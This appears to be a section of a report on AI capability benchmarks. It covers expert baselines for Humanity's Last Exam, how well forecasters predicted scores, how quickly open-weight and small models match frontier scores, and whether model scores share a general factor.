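A team of experts is a more demanding comparison, and a fairer test of whether models know what specialists know. GPQA's 65% is already a team score, since each specialist answered questions only in their own field. For HLE, the audits suggest an upper limit of about 85% for a team with time to discuss each question, but a team whose members answered alone might score no higher than the GPQA specialists did. Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% is just below the lower figure, so as of September 2026 models had probably not yet passed a team of experts, though nobody can be confident of this without giving a team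 the exam.

How much advantage a team has also depends on how its members work together. In biology, chemistry and health, further reviewers and replies from the question writers reduced disagreement from 25% to 18%. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter, which the others had missed. A panel that shares such knowledge should do better than the same people working separately.

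Taking the best expert for each question sets an even higher standard, which a model can match but not exceed. The best expert is usually the person who wrote the question, and the answer key is that person's answer. The writers would therefore score 100%, even on questions they got wrong, while a model that answered those correctly would be marked wrong. Some questions draw on a contributor's own unpublished experiments, and perhaps no one else could answer them. A rising score means that a model can reproduce more of the specialists' combined knowledge.

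Models are easiest to compare with people on questions that anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. In November 2026 the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to get all four prompts in a related group right, their average fell to 85.8%. Independent mistakes would produce most of that drop, since 0.97 to the fourth power is about 0.89. Across the 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image.

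## What forecasters expected and what happened

Forecasters have been predicting language models' scores on exam benchmarks since 2021, and their early forecasts for MMLU were far too low. When Phan and colleagues launched Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, o1 scored 8%, and they wrote that models might pass 50% by the end of the year. Most people who forecast HLE scores in 2025 guessed too high.

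### Scoring a spread of probabilities

In forecasting contests, forecasters usually give a probability distribution over the possible scores instead of a single number, which shows both what they expect and how unsure they are. Let F(x) be the probability that a forecaster gives to a score of x or lower. Once the real score is known, the value of F at that score is its place in the forecast. A value of 0.5 is exactly in the middle, and 0.99 means the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to anything higher. If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. One value of 0.95 proves little, since one in twenty should be that high or higher, but a run of them means the forecasts were too low, too narrow or both.

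The log score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. One version is

S = log₂(f(x)/u),

where f(x) is the probability that the forecaster put on a one-point band around the real score, and u is the probability that someone with no idea, spreading belief evenly over the whole range, would have put there. On a test marked from 0 to 100, u is 1%. A forecaster who scores zero did no better than that person, and each further point means twice as much probability on the truth.

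Suppose two forecasters both centre a bell curve on 57%, one with a standard deviation of 4 points and the other with 10 (both invented). The table gives their log scores for two possible results.

| Forecast | Result is 57% | Result is 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (standard deviation 4) | 3.3 | −2.1 |
| Wide (standard deviation 10) | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The narrow forecaster gains a little when exactly right but loses much more when 11 points off, because the narrow forecast gave only about 0.2% probability to the band around 68%, while the wide one gave it 2.2%. Being vague also lowers a forecaster's score, as the first column shows. On average, forecasters score best by stating the spread they believe.

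### MMLU from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, to run a contest on four AI benchmarks. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

Forecasters expected models to score 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. Gopher passed that within three months of the forecasting contest's close, and by the deadline Chinchilla had reached 67.6%, far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distribution. They underestimated progress by more on competition mathematics and by less on a test of video understanding. They were slightly too optimistic on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered images.

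Steinhardt had also underestimated progress, and for the next round he published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022. The Hypermind median for June 2023 was then 72.5%. He argued that this was too low because combining two existing models, Chinchilla and Google's mathematics model Minerva, would already give 74.2%. The Hypermind forecasters had another four weeks to adjust, but GPT-4's 86.4% still fell far outside their distribution. It was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's. The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was slightly higher than his and did slightly better.

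Steinhardt had also expected the gain to come from general improvements in language models, not from work aimed at MMLU. This was true of GPT-4, which had no special training for the test, though he had somewhat underestimated how much a larger model would add.

One participant in the Hypermind contest did not forecast on the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some of the others may therefore have been forecasting what OpenAI would publish and when, since the company already had the result.

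### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about MMLU in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from June to October participants answered 172 forecasting questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting on general subjects. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October, less than five months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

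By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The experts had given the actual MMLU result a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters had given it 7.2%. Because the score is on a continuous scale, these are presumably the probabilities of a result at least that high. If so, the result was at about the 75th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 93rd percentile of the superforecasters'.

| Who forecast MMLU | When | For | Central forecast | Result's place in the forecast |
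|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August–September 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | far upper tail |
| Hypermind | July–August 2022 | June 2023 | about 72.5% | beyond the upper tail |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | | 66th percentile |
| Tournament experts | June–October 2022 | 2024 | | about 75th percentile |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2024 | | about 93rd percentile |

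A well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome that high a quarter of the time, so the experts' result on this question alone looks respectable. But both groups' forecasts were also too low on the tournament's three other AI questions with known answers. Across the four questions, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The same improvements in language models caused all four misses, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

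Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts. Neither group underestimated progress in every technology, since both were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

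Open Philanthropy (2023), an American grant-maker, found the same split in a larger set of 69 Metaculus questions about AI progress that had answers by June 2023. Metaculus users had set their forecasts too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. Most of the questions closed before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so the analysis mostly covers forecasts made with little or no knowledge of either.

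### Humanity's Last Exam in 2025

Phan and colleagues called a score above 50% "plausible" but gave no probability, so their forecast cannot be given a log score. Its date and threshold can still be checked, and it was too optimistic for models without tools. In December 2025, Google reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that the model of that name scored 41.0%, nine points short of the threshold.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, published on 11 December 2025, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 36.6% without tools and 50.0% with web search and Python. If OpenAI used all 2,500 public questions, a rounded 50.0% means 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 correct answers, and only 1,251 is more than half.

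Tools helped some other models more than they helped Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, with figures from February 2026, reports that tools added 8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 13 for Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Deep Think had risen to 48.4% without tools, so the forecast was wrong by months rather than years.

Small crowds answered the same question on forecasting websites. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) opened in March 2025, when most leading models scored under 10%. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, where people traded on predictions with play money, split the possible scores into ten bands. The table shows where Google's 41.0% fell in each forecast, interpolating between the bands.

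| Forecast of the best HLE score in 2025 | Median | Chance of more than 50% | Place of 41.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 14 forecasters | 64.6% | just over 75% | below the 25th percentile |
| Metaculus, 24 forecasters | 55.4% | not shown | not shown |
| Manifold, earlier prices | about 44% | 37% | about the 44th percentile |
| Manifold, later prices | about 53% | 57% | about the 23rd percentile |

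The Metaculus medians were 14 and 24 points above the result without tools. Even the 50.0% result with tools would have been just below the 14-person forecast's lower quartile of 50.6%. The Manifold traders started close to the actual result and then moved away from it. In another Manifold market, *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, the price for a score above 50% was 55% at one point and later fell to 11%.

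None of these forecasts missed badly by the standard of the first Hypermind contest, because they were wide enough to leave plenty of probability on the real result, but the direction of the errors had changed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public statements, finds that most of the predictions about 2025 that it checked were too high. It marks as false one prediction that a model would reach 75% on HLE by the end of the year. It also warns that people who publish striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect striking progress, so they are a poor sample of forecasters.

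A larger survey on other benchmarks was more accurate. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had worked or studied in AI and expected it to advance quickly. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The medians were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), 13 too low on OSWorld (using a computer) and 20 too low on Cybench (cybersecurity contests).

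The 2025 evidence suggests that forecasters had corrected much of their old bias on benchmarks in general but overcorrected on HLE, where only a few dozen people took part. For 2026, Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) covers the best HLE score on the Center for AI Safety's own dashboard, which stood at 38.3% on 2 February. The first forecasters gave a final score under 50% no chance. That was reckless ten months ahead, since the log score for being wrong is minus infinity. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% in September on text questions in a different organisation's test, which suggests that the final score will reach 50%.

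### Why the forecasts missed

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part in 2021, complained about the limit on the MMLU question in his notes at the time. He later estimated a 40% chance that, without it, his 90% interval would have included the 2022 result. The limit can't explain why the central forecast was ten points too low. Steinhardt paid another group about $2,500 for a forecast on competition mathematics with no such limit, and models' June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

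Anchoring on the current score explains more of the forecasters' error. In July 2022, the Hypermind median forecast for the best MMLU score in June 2023 was five points above Chinchilla's 67.6%. One participant suspected that the platform encouraged anchoring by plotting current scores beside the question. The best score had risen from 48.9% in September 2020 to 67.6% in March 2022, or about one point a month. Continuing at that rate would have brought it to 83% in June 2023, three points below GPT-4's score and more than ten above the Hypermind median.

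Nobody could have drawn that line in August 2021, when the benchmark was less than a year old, but the tournament gives some support to such crude methods. Over all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group medians beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An algorithm that predicted no change would have been very inaccurate on MMLU, but it also beat the individual forecasters overall, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

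Some forecasters were also working from old information. In the tournament's early stage, the superforecasters set their 95th percentile for competition mathematics in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one forecaster cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. In the 2025 survey, some entrants based their SWE-bench Verified forecasts on a best score of 55%, when OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%.

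When a single release can raise scores sharply, a forecast for a fixed date is partly a guess about release schedules. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the first Hypermind forecasts fell due, and a delay of one day would have made the miss on mathematics much smaller. GPT-4 raised the best MMLU score by 11 points, which made the Hypermind median's miss larger, but the median would have been too low even without GPT-4 because Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2% in 2022. In the Metaculus questions that Open Philanthropy studied, none of the biggest misses seemed to come from a result published just before the deadline.

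Forecasters may also have overlooked that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. In 2021 and 2022 the best MMLU scores were on the steep middle part of that curve, so forecasters who expected progress to slow because the remaining questions were harder would have guessed too low.

Some forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified even though they had considered the curve that scores tend to follow. They argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve, and guessed that models would be near the maximum score by the end of 2025. The best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling, and doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, since estimates of the error rate are 5% to 10%.

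HLE was harder to forecast because the best scores in early 2025 were still near the floor, where the curve is little help. Phan and colleagues reasoned from earlier benchmarks on which models had gone from near zero to nearly perfect in a short time. HLE scores without tools rose by about 33 points in 2025, more than MMLU scores rose in any year, but the forecasters had expected an even larger gain.

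Forecasters may also have given too little attention to the ceiling on scores. The 14-person Metaculus forecast put a quarter of its probability on scores above 75.1%, which is about the ceiling that the revision by Zhai and colleagues implies. In the AI Digest's survey, some people forecast scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, above the maximum they could have calculated from the survey.

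## How long smaller and open models take to match the best scores

The model that sets a record on an exam is usually large, expensive to train, and available only through its developer's service. Other developers then match the score with models that are smaller, cheaper, or free to download. Forecasts of the best score do not cover this delay, although it determines how soon almost anyone can use a capability that one company had.

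### Measuring the lag

Choose a test and a score s. Let T(s) be the date when the first model of any kind reached s, and T_K(s) the date when the first model of kind K did. The lag is then

L_K(s) = T_K(s) − T(s).

If no model of kind K has reached s, the lag is at least the time since T(s).

K can stand for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for small models, or for models that run on one consumer graphics card. A model that people run at home has to be both open-weight and fairly small, so its lag tends to be longer than that of open-weight models as a whole.

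According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 60% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, on 12 September 2024.

| Kind of model | First in Epoch AI's data to reach 60% | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on one gaming card | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 22 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Under 10 billion parameters | EXAONE-Deep-7.8B | 19 March 2025 | 6.2 months |
| Under 5 billion parameters | Hunyuan-4B | 4 August 2025 | 10.7 months |

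The lag for open-weight models of any size was at most 4.3 months, because the DeepSeek model is open-weight. These figures are sensitive to the chosen score. At 57%, the lag for models that run on a gaming card falls to three months, because Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 57.5% in December 2024. The test has only 198 questions, so a three-point difference is within random error.

### Open-weight models behind closed ones

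Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid relying on one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting this formula to many scores gives each model a value of C, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. On the rescaled index, GPT-4 is at about 126 and GPT-5 is at 150.

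In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the fits they made to resampled benchmark scores, so a model that was probably somewhat worse could pass. Requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the leading model's raises the average lag to six months.

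The gap in scores averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the apparent increase in the lag may be noise. The gap closed in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

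The measured lag also depends heavily on when models are released. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. It was apparently the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5's 150.0, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out. But the next clear advance by a closed model was Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 in November 2025, so the lag at a score of 151.6 was only about five months.

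An open model can also match an earlier model's score within months and still be far behind the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the lag may be longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The lag also depends on the skill. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

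### Running a frontier score at home

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on one top gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500, match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% and 84% seven months earlier. The lag is ten months if counted from September 2024, when OpenAI reported that o1 scored 78% on GPQA Diamond.

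EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, did far better than GPT-4 on the same science questions. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, an outside estimate. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

### How followers catch up

Much of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". In the textbook version, the teacher gives a probability p(y) to each possible next token y, and training adjusts the student's probabilities q(y) to reduce

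−Σ p(y) log q(y).

Ordinary pre-training gives the student only the token that came next. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible, so each example carries more information. Developers who can't see those probabilities can instead train the student on the teacher's written answers, including its worked reasoning.

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, and the version DeepSeek trained this way scored 62% in January 2025 with the same number of parameters.

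A strong model can also write practice problems and textbook-style explanations, or pick out the most useful pages from web text. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on such selected and machine-written text. A small model trained this way spends less of its training on material that doesn't help with exams. Later developers also benefit from knowing that a score is attainable, and sometimes from published accounts of how the first developer reached it.

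How much training compute followers save is in dispute. Suppose the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of g each year. A developer with 1/r of the first model's compute can then match it after

log r / log g

years. With a tenth of the compute, the wait is 25 months if g is 3, ten months if g is 16, and seven months if g is 60.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. The standard earlier estimate was a factor of 3 per year, based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covering only pre-training. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the paper identifies successive models that reached the score with less training compute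 than any before, and fits a line through them. The median slope is 16 and a weighted average is 60. The individual slopes ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, because some of the lines rest on few models. MIRI's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that such rates seemed "reasonable (maybe slightly high)" for the cost of reaching a benchmark score. He thought the rates overestimated the improvement in algorithms, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks. He agreed that 3 was too low for followers.

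The estimated saving in compute also depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and reached 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026. Grok 4 had reached 147.4 the previous July with about 86 times as much compute. A month after Grok 4, GPT-5 reached 150.0 with about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The saving looks very large when measured from Grok 4, but much of it reflects how much compute xAI used. It seems safe to say that the compute needed to match a given score falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, but not to give a much more precise estimate.

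*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of using a model to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The drop came from competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

### Japanese health licences and software testing certificates

These estimates rely mainly on well-known, mostly English benchmarks. Smaller and open models do less well on exams in less common languages and trades. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on five recent years of Japan's 11 national licensing exams for health professions. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions for one closed model and three open-weight models.

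| Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | Qwen3.5 397B | Qwen3.5 9B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 95.5% | 86.5% | 68.9% | 60.6% |
| Physician | 98.0% | 94.4% | 79.7% | 72.1% |
| Nurse | 97.8% | 92.3% | 79.8% | 75.6% |
| Midwife | 94.3% | 81.1% | 66.5% | 61.8% |
| Orthoptist | 92.2% | 76.5% | 54.4% | 43.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on the Japanese exams, nine points ahead of Qwen3.5 397B, the best open-weight model. Qwen3.5 came out about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly matched it on the ECI, scoring 146.1 against 146.7. The lag on the Japanese exams is therefore more than eight months, unless different reasoning settings explain the gap.

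The gap also varies by profession. It is under four points for physicians and almost 16 for orthoptists, who treat disorders of eye movement. All the exams are in Japanese, so language alone can't explain the difference. Models probably have less text to learn from about an orthoptist's work, as with reactor operation, and a model with fewer parameters probably loses the rarer facts first. On questions with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.7% and Qwen3.5 397B averaged 63.6%.

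xAI's Grok 4.20, a closed model, averaged 82.4%, below three open-weight models. The models adapted to medicine did worst. MedGemma 4B, which passes MedQA, averaged 34.0% on the Japanese exams. MedGemma 27B averaged 60.6%, compared with 82.0% for Qwen3.5 27B, a newer general-purpose model of the same size.

*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) tested 60 models on 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers. The exams have 1,171 multiple-choice questions in total and a pass mark of 65%. Only Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, both closed models, passed all 30. The best open-weight model, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, passed 27.

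This gap is less certain than the Japanese one. Passing all 30 exams is a strict standard, because a model with a 97% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about 40% of the time. Another version of GPT-5, which Ul Haq and Cabot describe as having the same parameters, failed at least one. Ul Haq and Cabot also left out Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family, because its answers took too long, so there may have been stronger open-weight models than Nemotron Nano. The sample exams are public, so they could have been in any of the models' training data.

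### Why a matched score can overstate the match

A developer can raise a small model's score on a known test by training it on similar questions and keeping the version that scores best. Even without contamination, this can raise the score more than it raises ability elsewhere. Comparing a model's scores on two tests can reveal the difference. The models below all scored about 60% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data.

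| Model | Date | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | undisclosed | 60% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | undisclosed | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 15 billion | 60% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
| Hunyuan-7B | August 2025 | 7.5 billion | 60% | 58% |
| Hunyuan-4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61% | 52% |

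The Qwen and DeepSeek models match the earlier frontier models on both tests, so the small models' gains are not confined to one set of questions. The two Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent, match them on only one. Hunyuan-4B's MMLU-Pro score is close to the 50% that Claude 2.1 got in November 2023, so it lags by more than 20 months on that exam and about 11 on the other. Some of the gap between those two lags could come from differences in how the tests were run.

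Phi-4 shows a similar pattern against GPT-4o. It scored higher on GPQA Diamond (57.5% to 49%) but lower on MMLU-Pro (71% to 74%). On LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, Phi-4 was rated 1,258 and GPT-4o 1,343, a gap that means people should prefer GPT-4o's answer about 62% of the time. Voters may reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer, but they ask whatever they choose, which is harder for a developer to prepare for than a fixed set of science questions.

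Distillation can produce a similar mismatch even when the developer isn't training for a particular test. The student model learns from the teacher model's answers to the developer's questions, so it comes closest to the teacher on the subjects those questions cover. If they are mostly math and science problems in English, the student will probably be much closer to the teacher on GPQA than on the Japanese exam for orthoptists.

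## Whether scores on different tests rise together

A model that beats another on one test usually beats it on others too, a pattern psychologists have studied in people for more than a century. Hunyuan-4B, a small Tencent model, is an exception. It matched o1-mini on GPQA Diamond but trailed it by 22 points on MMLU-Pro.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. People with larger vocabularies, for example, tend to be better at picturing shapes. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between such tests as 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, contributes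 to performance on all of them.

Researchers look for a general factor by asking how much of the variation in scores one quantity can capture. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between test-takers. This sum is the first component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

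(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

With 12 tests and r = 0.47, the general factor's share of the variation is 51%. With only five tests it rises to 58%, so using fewer tests makes the general factor look stronger. In people, the share is usually 40% to 50% under factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each test.

A large general factor could come from one underlying ability, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that it would also appear if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

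### Why models may differ from people

Correlated scores across models have another explanation, which has little to do with ability in Spearman's sense. A sample of models from 2019 to 2025 is like a group of six-year-olds and adults. Scores on any two tests would correlate strongly in that group, because the adults would do better on both.

If release date were the only link between two tests, the correlation between their scores would be the product of each test's correlation with date. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that date explained 47% of the variation between models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. The correlations with date are the square roots, 0.69 and 0.85, and their product is 0.58. Date alone would therefore make scores on these two tests correlate more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests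 usually do.

Size and training data could also make scores on different tests rise together. A model with more parameters and more compute tends to do better on tests of all kinds, and most developers train on much the same public text. Developers also work to raise scores on all the well-known benchmarks, whereas people are not designed to do well on a particular set of tests.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks it tracks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that release date and training compute strongly affect these figures, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

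### Three analyses across models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024) and Krakauer used principal component analysis. Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
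| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *People, typical result* | | | 40–50% |

Ilić and Gignac took their models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post one. They started with 3,862 and removed near-duplicates. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73. They had expected four narrower factors beneath a general factor, but the data supported only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

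Nine of the 12 tests were groups of MMLU questions, which limited their variety. The three groups on specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the tests involved shapes or spatial puzzles, which are a standard part of intelligence testing, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this probably inflated the general factor. Longer tests also contain less random error, which raises correlations, but the average correlation among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer was 0.63, still above the human figure.

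Ruan and colleagues used only base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained on instructions. Their first component was roughly an average of all the scores. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together the three explained about 97% of the variation in scores. Within each family of models, which are built to the same recipe, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the variation in that component.

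The component is still useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues fitted their method to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and report that it precisely predicted GPT-4's performance on tests made up of multi-step tasks.

To test the effect of release date, Krakauer subtracted the score that a model's date would predict and repeated the analysis on what remained. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive. Date therefore explains some of the pattern but not most of it. The 77% could still reflect model size, because developers release large and small models in the same month.

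Krakauer's argument that the general factor has weakened since 2024 is much less secure. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. By late 2024, models were also scoring near the maximum on several of these benchmarks, where differences between scores are mostly noise. Krakauer calls his conclusions provisional because the samples are small.

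He also reports that after he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. That average is almost entirely a result of arithmetic, because when five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation near −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics was still correlated with GPQA (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), so models may have some specialised strengths as well as a general one.

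Other studies have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that Burnell and colleagues found three and Ilić found one. It attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

These analyses need models that took the same tests, but few models from 2020 share an unsaturated test with models from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this with the formula given in the previous section, in which a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%.

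Suppose two benchmarks have the same slope of 3 and difficulties of 1.5 and 3 (invented values). Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, in the raw units they use before rescaling. The formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 57% on the easier test and 1.5% on the harder one, and that GPT-5 would score 97% and 26%. A later model that scored 80% on the harder test would have an estimated capability of about 3.5, even if it never took the easier one. The models that took both tests put them on a common scale, much as repeated questions do for two sittings of the bar exam.

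Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Capability and difficulty have no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For publication, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By October 2026, Epoch AI's published index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models and corrected for guessing and for known errors in answer keys.

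The method assumes that one number describes each model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

### What is left after the first component

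Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index, using only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variation, much less than in the earlier studies, probably because the tests were more varied and the models were released closer together. Many scores were missing, and filling the gaps with scores from similar models may have made the first component look stronger than it is.

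The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at using a computer and completing office tasks, but weak at video questions and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything at once, or they may have many separate abilities that developers pay to improve because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

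### Puzzles and games far from the exam format

The ARC-AGI tests come closer than any exam to the spatial puzzles missing from Ilić and Gignac's study. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles require almost no knowledge. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored 60%, and panels of people solved every puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests.

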